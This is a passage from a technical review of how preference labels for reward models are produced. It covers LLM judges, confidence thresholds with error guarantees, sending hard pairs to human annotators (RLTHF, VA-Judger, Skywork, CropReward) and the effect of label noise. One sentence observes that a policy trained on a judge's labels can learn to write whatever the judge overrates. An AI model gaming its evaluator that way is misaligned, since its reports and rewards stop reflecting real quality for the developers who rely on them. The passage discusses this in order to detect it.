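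In the separate comparison with existing human preferences, unanimous labels matched the human preference 83.1% of the time, only 2.6 percentage points above Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. If the three judges had made independent mistakes, unanimous labels would have matched about 98% of the time, given the judges' individual accuracies. Some of the shortfall comes from human labels that other people would dispute, which no panel can match reliably, and the rest comes from mistakes the judges share.

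Models also appear to share preferences in other tasks. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models which direction a research project should take next. The models often chose differently from the human authors, and agreement between models suggested that they shared some of these preferences. When every model on a panel gives the same answer to a question like this, their agreement may only reflect a preference that people do not share.

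Judges can also score each response separately, so that the developer can keep the pairs with a large score gap. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied separate scoring to records of AI agents using tools over many steps. Three judges scored each record from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. Cases went to further review if the judges' scores differed by two or more points, if the judges disagreed about a critical fault, or if two records tied. The researchers discarded cases that remained unclear. They classed a pair as easy if the median scores differed by at least two points and as hard if they differed by one. Another judge then compared the two records in each pair directly, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it confirmed the order.

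Two people checked 291 of these pairs and agreed well with each other, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task. The pairs were therefore reasonably clear to people, but the audit gives no figure for how often the automatic label matched the human choice. The judges later tested on the dataset were much less accurate on longer records, so a score gap that is reliable for short answers may not be reliable for long agent tasks.

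### Stated and measured confidence

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found that asking a judge how confident it is, the most direct way to look for doubtful labels, did not help find mistakes. The paper tested four open models from 2024 on three sets of human preferences, and measured how often a correct judgement came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The scores were between 45% and 50%, no better than chance.

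The probability that a judge gives to its answer was more informative, at 66% to 80%. Badshah and colleagues improved on it by averaging the probability of A over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, and computing the entropy of the average, p:

s = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50%, and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. In the earlier example, the judge is 95% confident in A when A comes first, but its average over both orders is 61%. That average has an entropy of 0.67, which correctly marks the pair as very uncertain. Entropy scored 69% to 82% and did better than the plain probability for every model on every dataset.

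Another method estimates confidence from disagreement between simulated annotators. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) prompted a judge five times, each time with a few labels from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4 Turbo on general chat responses, this raised the chance that a correct judgement had higher confidence than an incorrect one from 64% to 72%. Badshah and colleagues found that their two-query measure did better on the two smaller models where they compared the methods. Both methods need access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

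Stated confidence is still unreliable in at least one newer model. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when a description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was so informative that the predictions were almost perfect. Perhaps the model misinterpreted the question about confidence, but a developer who kept the predictions with the highest stated confidence would have kept the worst ones.

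### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Measured confidence can rank labels by reliability, but it doesn't show how many are wrong. When Badshah and colleagues accepted every judgement with a probability of at least 90%, between 18% and 25% of the accepted labels on MT-Bench differed from human labels. The developer therefore needs some human labels to find a confidence level that gives an acceptable error rate.

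Jung and colleagues used about 500 such labels, called the calibration set. The developer chooses a maximum error rate α, and the method finds a confidence threshold λ for which

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The judge abstains on every pair below the threshold. The threshold can still be wrong by chance, because the calibration set is a sample. The developer therefore also chooses a limit, δ, on the probability of a wrong threshold. Jung and colleagues set δ to 10%.

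Suppose α is also 10%. The method starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted calibration pairs and computes an upper bound, the highest true error rate that would still give so few errors at least 10% of the time:

| Minimum confidence | Accepted pairs | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
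| 0.95 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The method stops before the bound exceeds 10%, so the threshold here is 0.95 and the judge labels 40% of the pairs. It rejects a threshold of 0.90, even though the observed error rate there is 8%, because an 8% rate in 300 pairs could easily come from a true rate above 10%. Small samples make the bound much looser. Even with no errors, it takes at least 22 accepted pairs to bring the bound below 10%.

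Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries with three judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral 7B, the cheapest, judged every pair first. Pairs on which it was not confident enough went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5 was not confident enough either. With a target of 90% agreement, the judges labelled 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the guarantee set by δ. With a threshold based on the observed error rate instead of the upper bound, GPT-4 Turbo labelled 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the three judges labelled 63.2% of pairs at a target of 85%.

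SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, uses a more permissive rule. Each correct label that the judge would give on the calibration set counts −α, each wrong one counts 1 − α, and the total must be at most −1. With α at 10%, this is the same as

errors − 0.1 × accepted pairs ≤ −1

The −1 leaves room for one new pair, which can add at most 0.9 to the total. SCOPE picks the loosest threshold that satisfies the rule. With 300 accepted pairs and 24 errors, the total is −6, so SCOPE would accept the 0.90 threshold that the stricter method rejected. It would allow up to 29 errors among those 300 pairs.

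SCOPE keeps the error rate below α on average across possible calibration sets, but the rate can exceed α for a particular set. In the experiments, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, so many individual splits were probably above 10%. With Jung and colleagues' method, the error rate exceeds α for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets, but fewer pairs are labelled.

Coverage, the share of pairs the judge labels, depends on the judge, the data and the error limit. With SCOPE and a 10% limit, the smallest judge labelled 25% of MT-Bench pairs and the largest 54%. On RewardBench, coverage ranged from 59% to 98%. Lowering the limit to 5% reduced the largest judge's coverage of MT-Bench to 7%. A developer who wants labels with very few errors for ordinary chat data may therefore find that the judge abstains on nearly all pairs.

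Pairs on which judges abstain tend to be harder for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of a set of pairs from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the judges had labelled, and 82% on pairs where the judges had abstained. The two groups of pairs did not differ significantly in how similar their responses were in length or wording, so the judges were not simply abstaining when responses looked alike.

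A judge can also be uncertain about a pair that people find clear. Lail separates uncertainty due to human disagreement from uncertainty due to gaps in what the judge has learned, because extra labels reduce only the second kind. On sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, choosing pairs by the estimated amount of the second kind removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, for the same number of new labels. A much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels, did about as well.

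### When new pairs differ from the calibration set

The guarantees assume that the calibration pairs and the new pairs come from the same source, as if someone had shuffled them together and divided them at random. They apply to the accepted labels as a whole, not to each type of question. Suppose 95% of accepted pairs are general questions with an 8% error rate, and 5% are medical questions with a 48% error rate. The overall error rate is 10%, so a guarantee of at most 10% holds, although nearly half of the medical labels are wrong. If the share of medical questions among accepted pairs later rises to 30%, the overall error rate doubles to 20%, even though the judge has not changed.

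New response models can cause a similar shift. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and labelling responses from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of splits, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for developers who add a new model to their data, but the prompts in both groups came from the same site. The test also did not include a policy trained on the judge's labels. Such a policy can learn to write whatever the judge overrates, so the judge could be both more confident and more often wrong on its responses. Having people label some of the new responses would show whether this has happened.

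The guarantee concerns agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, so more calibration data cannot correct for their mistakes. If lay annotators prefer a fluent but wrong medical answer, a judge that makes the same choice counts as correct.

### Research proposals that experts can tell apart

Judges can also do badly on comparisons that are fairly clear to experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal.

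The benchmark contains 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. To estimate human accuracy, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The higher score matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

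The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly on 60% of the pairs, and most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error, about ten points, is too large to rank the models reliably, but the gap between the models and the researchers is clear. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question in its prompt. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

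A judge's labels for these pairs are little better than chance, even though the large gap in experts' scores would class the pairs as easy. A confidence threshold calibrated on similar pairs would probably make the judge abstain on nearly all of them. A threshold calibrated on ordinary chat data can't be relied on to do this, because the judge may be just as confident about research proposals as about ordinary chat responses.

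## Reserving human annotators for the hard comparisons

Pairs on which a judge abstains still need labels before the reward model can learn from them. The obvious next step is to ask human annotators to label only those pairs. Projects differ in how they find the hard pairs and how they use the human labels.

Researchers were directing human effort this way before language models served as judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained several reward models on comparisons of short video clips and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The remaining pairs got no label, and in some tasks this rule worked worse than picking pairs at random. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic divided the work by subject. People compared responses for helpfulness, a language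 model compared them for harmlessness using written principles, and a reward model was trained on both kinds of label. Later projects divide the work between people and language models by difficulty.

### Sorting pairs by their source

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that compares two short generated videos with sound, both made from the same text prompt. They decided whether people or a model would label each pair before anyone had watched it. Each easy pair combined a clip from Ovi, a fairly weak video generator, with one from a stronger generator, LTX-2 or daVinci-MagiHuman. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can process video, labelled these 4,390 pairs. Most of the hard pairs were two clips from the same generator, made with different random seeds. People labelled all 9,146 hard pairs and marked which qualities, such as sound or picture, had decided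 their choice.

In pilot studies of 200 pairs each, Gemini chose the same clip as people in 80% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. The difference is too large to be chance, but 80% is low for pairs that are supposed to be easy. At that rate, about 880 of Gemini's 4,390 labels differ from a person's choice. Always preferring the stronger generator's clip would have cost nothing and might have been more accurate, but the paper does not report how often people preferred it. It also does not report how often two people agree on the hard pairs. If they often disagree, that explains part of Gemini's 60%, and a single human label may not be much more reliable than Gemini's.

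People still labelled 68% of the pairs, so if every human label cost the same, dividing the work this way saved only about a third of the labelling cost.

Gemini's labels also served to teach a format. VA-Judger writes an evaluation before it chooses, giving each clip a score from 1 to 10 on five qualities. Its training had three stages:

1. Qwen3-Omni, an open model that processes video and sound, learned to imitate Gemini's evaluations of the easy pairs.
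2. Gemini evaluated the hard pairs, and the researchers kept the roughly 4,500 evaluations that reached the same choice as the human annotators. The model learned to imitate these.
3. The model evaluated the hard pairs itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the human labels. Half of the reward depended on the choice. The other half depended on scoring the preferred clip higher on the qualities that people had marked.

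Suppose an annotator prefers a clip for both its sound and its picture. An evaluation that chooses the same clip but scores it higher only for sound earns 0.75, the average of 1 for the correct choice and ½ for matching one of the two reasons.

The second stage filters out evaluations that contradict the human label, so the model is not trained on the pairs where people corrected Gemini. The third stage brings those pairs back by training on nearly all of the human labels.

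The table shows how often the model matched human choices on 1,150 test pairs after each stage. The unfamiliar generators are five commercial systems whose clips did not appear in training.

| Model | Easy pairs (400) | Hard pairs (250) | Unfamiliar generators (500) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| After stage 1, Gemini's labels | 72.0% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 62.4% |
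| After stage 2, filtered evaluations | 74.5% | 63.6% | 60.2% | 65.9% |
| After stage 3, human labels | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Training on Gemini's labels produced about two thirds of the improvement on easy pairs. On clips from unfamiliar generators, it added only 1.2 points, which may be due to chance, while the two stages that used human labels added 7.2. This may be because every easy training pair included a clip from Ovi, so the model could do well on easy pairs by learning to recognise Ovi's faults.

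Each stage builds on the previous one, and Huang and colleagues did not test them separately. They did not train a version on Gemini's own choices for the hard pairs, or one that skipped the easy pairs. The human-labelled stages also used four times as many training steps as the first stage. The results therefore don't show that this division of labour is better than another at the same cost.

The paper's appendix compares VA-Judger with 32 existing automatic scores. One of these, CLAP, measures how well the sound fits the prompt and uses no preference labels. On pairs from unfamiliar generators, it agreed with people 66.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for VA-Judger. This may be luck, because CLAP was the best of many scores on these pairs and close to chance on the others. But it suggests that 63.4% is not a high standard.

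The reward model was still useful for training. Huang and colleagues used it to improve LTX-2 and had 20 people choose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts. People chose the clip from the improved model 62% of the time, the clip from a version trained on a mixture of automatic scores 28%, and the clip from the original LTX-2 10%. The paper also describes a control in which the untrained Qwen3-Omni supplies the reward, but the results table leaves it out, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the preference labels.

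### Searching for the machine's mistakes

Developers who start with an existing collection of pairs may not know which ones are hard. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label every pair, then uses a reward model trained on those labels to look for the ones most likely to be wrong.

A reward model can be used to find mistakes in its own training data because it mainly learns patterns that many labels share, since it uses the same weights for every pair. If most labels favour accurate summaries and a few favour inaccurate ones, the model will usually score the accurate summary higher, even in pairs where the label favours the inaccurate one.

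For each pair, the researchers subtract the reward model's score for the response labelled as rejected from its score for the response labelled as chosen. They then plot these gaps from largest to smallest. The curve falls steeply at first, flattens in the middle and falls steeply again at the end, where the gaps are negative. A negative gap means that the reward model gave the higher score to the response labelled as rejected.

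Three points divide the curve. The elbow is where the first steep fall ends, and the knee is where the second one begins. The researchers find both from the slope of the curve. For the reflection point, they take the gap at the elbow, change its sign and find where the curve reaches that value. If the elbow is at a gap of 3, the reflection point is at −3, where the reward model gives the label only a 5% chance of being right. Each part of the curve gets a different treatment:

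| Part of the curve | Likely quality of the machine labels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the elbow | Mostly correct | Keep the labels |
| Between the elbow and the knee | Mixed | Keep the labels that are far enough from the knee |
| Between the knee and the reflection point | Often wrong | Ask people, starting at the reflection point |
| Beyond the reflection point | Nearly always wrong | Reverse the labels without asking anyone |

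The method treats the pairs with the most extreme disagreement as obvious mistakes and corrects them automatically, so they do not go to people.

A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the retained machine labels, and the process repeats. Two settings control the mixture. The back-off ratio sets how far before the knee the researchers stop keeping machine labels. A high ratio gives cleaner data but leaves out more of the moderately difficult pairs. Xu and colleagues set it to 60% for the first three rounds and then lowered it in steps to 10%. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labelled pair appears in the training data, which keeps the many machine labels from outweighing the few human ones. They set it to 4. A ratio of 8 gave worse results, probably because the model overfitted to the repeated pairs.

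To concentrate the human labels further, the researchers ran all the rounds on a random quarter of the dataset. People labelled 4% of this subset in each round, and the final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset. The human labels covered 6% or 7% of the full dataset, but about a quarter of the pairs in the subset.

### Accuracy with 6% of the labels

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training pairs, and on 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o's labels were right on 74.7% of HH-RLHF pairs and 78.8% of summary pairs. With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, and with human labels for 7% of the summary pairs, it reached 88.0%. Training another reward model on the relabelled full datasets raised accuracy to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on the summaries.

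If a human label costs $1.30 and a machine label costs one cent, labelling all of HH-RLHF by hand would cost about $209,000. Labelling all of it by machine and 6% of it by hand as well would cost about $14,000.

The researchers compared RLTHF with a simpler mixture, in which people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs and GPT-4o labels the rest. RLTHF's gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on summaries. Random selection therefore raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by only about one point.

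This comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing the right pairs. As the paper describes it, the random mixture keeps every remaining GPT-4o label, including the doubtful ones, and uses each human label once. RLTHF removes doubtful machine labels and repeats the human ones. A separate experiment, which started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, suggests that these two steps matter a great deal:

| Accuracy after five rounds | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
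|---|---|---|
| First reward model, before any rounds | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Human labels, with both | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without amplification and back-off, targeted human labels raised accuracy by less than a point over no human labels. In another test, removing only the amplification slowed progress in the early rounds but helped in later ones. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from leaving out doubtful machine labels. The paper does not apply the same two settings to randomly chosen human labels, which would be a fairer test of targeting.

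Choosing pairs for human labelling over several rounds improved results by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting all the labels at once, because each new reward model revealed different mistakes. Using more, smaller batches brought no clear further gain, and each batch means waiting for annotators and retraining the model, so the researchers recommend about two.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on the relabelled data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their outputs with those of the starting model on 4,000 test prompts per dataset:

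| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat the full set of human labels by about two points on both datasets. The researchers think its filtering removed noise that remained in the human labels. The differences are small enough that another training run might change them, but there is no sign that using fewer human labels made the policies worse.

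### Annotators who agree with a reward model

When RLTHF required a human label in these experiments, the researchers took it from the dataset instead of asking a person. This is a common way to test a labelling method cheaply, but they had first trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the summaries. The researchers treated the altered labels as correct in all experiments.

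Xu and colleagues attribute this to the many wrong human labels in both datasets. RLTHF selects pairs for human annotation when their labels do not fit the general pattern, so it would select an unusually large number of mislabelled pairs. The researchers also found that DPO worked better on the altered labels, with the win rate rising from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. This suggests that the changes corrected more mistakes than they introduced, at least when a language model judges the results.

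But the alteration makes the task much easier in two ways. First, every label now matches a reward model's ranking, so another reward model can learn to predict the labels with very high accuracy. The paper names only one kind of reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, so the same kind of model probably both altered the labels and learned to predict them. Second, the simulated annotators are always consistent on close pairs, whereas people are least consistent on these pairs, which make up most of what RLTHF sends to annotators.

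By a rough calculation, this could halve the measured improvement. Suppose that a quarter of the test labels were altered too, and that the final model is as likely to disagree with an altered label as with an unaltered one. Its 89.6% agreement with the test labels then corresponds to 70% agreement with the original human labels, since 0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25 = 0.70. GPT-4o's 74.7% corresponds to 62%, so the improvement shrinks from 14.9 points to about 7.5.

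An improvement of that size for 9,700 labels would still be worthwhile. But the claim that 6% of the labels are as good as all of them is about labels that a reward model had already made consistent. Nobody has shown that it holds for labels from real annotators.

The search also misses consistent errors by the judge, because it only finds machine labels that conflict with most other machine labels. Better test labels would not fix this. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns this preference, and the resulting wrong labels fall before the elbow, among those RLTHF treats as most reliable. Correct labels that favour a much shorter answer may fall beyond the reflection point, where RLTHF reverses them. As a safeguard, the user checks a small sample from before the elbow, less than 0.1% of the data. For HH-RLHF that is at most 161 pairs, enough to notice that the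 judge has misunderstood the task but too few to detect an error that affects 2% of the pairs.

### Human labels as tests and examples

Liu and colleagues at Skywork had people label a small part of their data so that machines could label the rest more accurately. They had collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Most of the pairs already had labels, but the quality of those labels was uncertain, so the team had to decide which ones to trust.

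The first of the project's two stages covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need and how to judge it. People checked these descriptions and labelled some of the pairs. Each round then had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
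2. For each human-labelled pair, retrieve unchecked pairs with a similar prompt and description, taking more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as worked examples.

The number of pairs to retrieve depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the method retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. For example, it retrieves eight new pairs for a human-labelled pair with a p of 0.3, four if p is 0.6, and one if p is 0.95.

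Unlike VA-Judger and RLTHF, this approach uses language models instead of people to judge the difficult retrieved pairs, which resemble those on which the reward model failed. The human labels show where the reward model is weak and how to judge such cases. To speed up the work, the project also gave annotators pairs with an objective answer first and had language models check the responses in advance. Annotators therefore did not spend most of their effort on the contested pairs.

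The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. The researchers trained a separate reward model on only the human-labelled pairs. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. They needed the judges only where the existing label conflicted with the first-stage reward model, which saved most of the cost of running them. In all, they kept 26 million pairs.

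Requiring agreement with a model trained only on human labels is a sensible precaution. Language models had produced many of the existing labels, and the first-stage reward model had been trained largely on machine labels, so the existing labels and the reward model could easily share a mistake.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The quantity of data alone did not explain the improvement. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding checked pairs brought steady gains, while adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial 80,000.

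### How much the human labels added

Liu and colleagues measured the value of the human work in two experiments, both limited to the first round because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. One compared ways of checking the same pool of pairs. Having language models check the labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Having people check them raised it by 2.3 points. Language models given human-labelled examples did 0.9 points better than without them.

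The other experiment compared three ways of working for the human annotators, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What annotators used | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the descriptions written by language models | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and detailed rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition so that they would not remember their answers. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided human judgement may only reflect differences between the sets. The gain of 3.2 is much too large to explain this way.

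Most of the benefit therefore came from the resources available to the annotators. Under the full rules, they had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. In a separate check against carefully verified labels, people using language models and retrieved examples matched 93% of labels on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones. People alone matched 81% and 76%, and language models alone matched 75% and 63%.

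These results support paying for human labels, but only careful ones. A project that saves money by sending hard pairs to people who just read two responses and click on one may gain very little. The experiments do not include language models with the same search tools and rules as the annotators. The researchers say they could not afford to use the newest reasoning models on a large scale, and such models might now close part of the gap.

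Liu and colleagues also tried to recover some of the 14 million rejected pairs by reversing their labels. Adding the relabelled pairs to the training data raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the rejected labels were apparently wrong rather than uncertain, although the researchers did not examine this part of the data closely and warn that it may contain noise.

### Varying the number of annotators

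Automatic methods can also determine how carefully people examine each pair, without labelling any pairs themselves. *CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to collect preferences between different ways of cropping a photograph. It used 1,019 photographs and 14 crops of each. Including the original, this gave 15 versions and 105 possible pairs per photograph, or 106,995 pairs in total.

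Five language models that can process images first judged every pair, choosing one version or calling the two equivalent. Their votes determined the number of human annotators:

| Votes of the five models | Human annotators |
|---|---|
| All five the same | 2 |
| Four to one, or three to one to one | 4 |
| Three to two, or two to two to one | 6 |

The annotators, 20 graduate students who specialised in image aesthetics and composition, did not see the votes. If they disagreed about a pair, one more annotator reviewed it, and the majority decided.

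Extra annotators are most useful for close pairs, which is the argument for varying their number. Ignoring ties, suppose that each annotator picks the better version of an easy pair with probability 0.9. Two annotators, with a third if they disagree, reach the right answer 97.2% of the time. Using six annotators, with a seventh if they split evenly, raises this by 2.5 points to 99.7%. On a close pair, where each annotator is right with probability 0.7, the same increase raises accuracy by 9 points, from 78.4% to 87.4%.

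The scheme is also safer than accepting unanimous machine labels. In Ryu and colleagues' study of grammar corrections, three judges agreed but contradicted a clear human consensus in 7 of 31 pairs. Under Sheng and colleagues' rules, agreement among the judges can reduce the number of people who check a pair, but two people would still have checked each of those 7 pairs and could have overruled the judges.

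This safeguard reduces the saving in human judgements. Every pair needs at least two, so the total was at least 214,000. If the models had been closely split on every pair, it would have been 642,000, before any extra reviews. The scheme therefore saved at most two thirds of the judgements that six annotators per pair would have made. It may have used more than the 321,000 needed for three annotators per pair. The paper does not report how often the models were unanimous, so the actual saving is unknown.

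The finished reward model predicted the human choice, including ties, in 76% of test pairs from general photographs and 78% from portraits. Of the existing scoring models trained on the same data, the best reached 71% on both. This is evidence that the labels were useful, but it does not show that varying the number of annotators was better than dividing the same number of judgements evenly.

### Doubts that another label can settle

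Split votes or low confidence may mean that the judge lacks knowledge an expert has, or that it correctly predicts that people will disagree. Selective judging does not distinguish between these cases, so it does not show whether an expert could help.

Lail separates them by keeping track of how much evidence supports a prediction. The judge predicts what share of people would choose each option. The method treats this prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels and adds any real labels to it. Past labels determine how many the prediction is worth. If m is the resulting estimate and p is the true share, which nobody knows exactly, the total uncertainty about the next label splits into two parts:

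H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

H is the entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that SCOPE uses. E[H(p)] is the disagreement among people, averaged over the plausible values of p. I is the uncertainty due to not knowing p, and collecting more labels reduces it.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split for two pairs, and each prediction counts as five labels. One pair has no human labels yet, while the other has 50, evenly split.

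| | No human labels | 50 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected disagreement among people | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Uncertainty that labels can reduce | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Both pairs have the same total uncertainty, so a rule based on it would rank them equally. But the reducible part is ten times as large for the pair without labels. For the other pair, the 50 labels already show that people disagree.

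In the experiment with three-sided dice, where the true probabilities were known, the two estimates measured different things. The estimate of reducible uncertainty correlated at 0.66 with the actual error of the predictions and at only 0.08 with how unpredictable the dice were. As the number of rolls per die increased to ten, this estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.05, while the estimate of unpredictability hardly changed.

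The test on real human disagreement was less demanding. It used sentence pairs that people had classified by whether one sentence follows from the other, and the judge was about equally reliable on all of them. The method therefore gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equivalent to about five labels, and ranked the pairs almost entirely by how many human labels they already had. That is why choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well.

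That simple rule would not help with most preference data, where a new pair has no human labels. The method would have to recognise unfamiliar pairs another way, such as by how little they resemble pairs that people have already labelled. Lail includes such measures, but there was little for them to detect in the sentence pairs. No public dataset combines many labels per item with large differences in how well a judge knows the material. For preference comparisons, nobody has tested whether a developer can tell in advance which of a judge's doubts an expert could settle.

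## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Judges, teacher models and people all label some pairs wrongly. If the mistakes are random, a reward model can still learn the right ranking, but it needs more data and underestimates how much better the chosen responses are. Mistakes that concentrate on certain kinds of pair are more dangerous, because the model can learn them as if they were preferences.

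### Random mistakes shrink the gaps

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and the labelling process then reverses each label with probability e, whatever the pair. A label favours A if someone chose A and the label survived, or if someone chose B and the process reversed it. The observed rate is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as e is below 50%, q is above 50% exactly when p is, so the better response still gets the higher score, but its lead shrinks. If p is 0.95 and e is 0.2, q is 0.77, and the score gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.94 to 1.21. Large gaps shrink the most because q can never exceed 1 − e. With 20% of labels reversed, the gap that best fits direct comparisons cannot exceed 1.39, however bad the worse response is.

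The shrunken gaps also no longer add up. If A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5, then A leads C by 3. With 20% of labels reversed, comparing A with B gives a gap of 0.80, as does comparing B with C, for a total of 1.60, but comparing A with C directly gives 1.22. No set of scores fits all three gaps exactly, so the reward model can only approximate them.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking the gaps between them uniformly doesn't change which response is selected. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps weaken the reward relative to the divergence penalty, so the policy improves less unless the developer lowers the penalty.

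### How much information survives

Without mistakes, a label carries p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the gap. With a share e of labels reversed at random, this falls to

I(d) = (1 − 2e)² [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]

The table shows what share of the original information remains:

| Labels reversed | Tied pair (p = 50%) | Fairly easy pair (p = 95%) | Very easy pair (p = 99.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
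| 1% | 96% | 82% | 39% |
| 5% | 81% | 45% | 10% |
| 20% | 36% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Wrong labels remove the most information from easy pairs, where one response is much better than the other. The size of the reward gap has to be estimated from how often the worse response wins, and at a gap of 5 it wins only 0.7% of the time. If the labelling process also reverses 5% of labels at random, almost 90% of the worse response's apparent wins are mistakes.

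Labelling errors weaken the case for cheap automatic labels on easy pairs. At equal cost, correct automatic labels on pairs with a gap of 5 carry about 110 times as much information about a shared weight as human labels on hard pairs. This advantage falls to about 43 times when 1% of the automatic labels are reversed, 11 times at 5% and 1.6 times at 20%. Errors affect the direction of the preference much less. Even with 20% of labels reversed, almost 80% of the labels on a very easy pair still favour the better response.

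### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers usually estimate the error rate e by comparing automatic labels with human ones, but the share of mismatches is not e, because people make mistakes too. Suppose a judge agrees with single human labels on 78% of pairs, and 85% of the human labels are right. If the judge and the person make mistakes independently, the judge's error rate is 10%, not 22%. It is 7% if they are never wrong on the same pair, and 37% if the judge repeats every human mistake.

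Published noise rates need the same caution. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy labels in common preference data at 20% to 40%. Its 22% figure for machine-labelled summaries is simply the share of pairs on which the judge used by Lee and colleagues disagreed with the annotators.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the label noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. If 39% of the labels were reversed at random, no reward model could match more than about 61% of them, because random reversals cannot be predicted. But the best model Kim and colleagues trained on human labels matched 71.8% of the labels in the helpfulness part. Either the estimate is too high for that part, or many of the errors follow patterns that a model can learn. The *Optimal Transport*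 paper describes the noise as dependent on the pair, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

### Mistakes that depend on the pair

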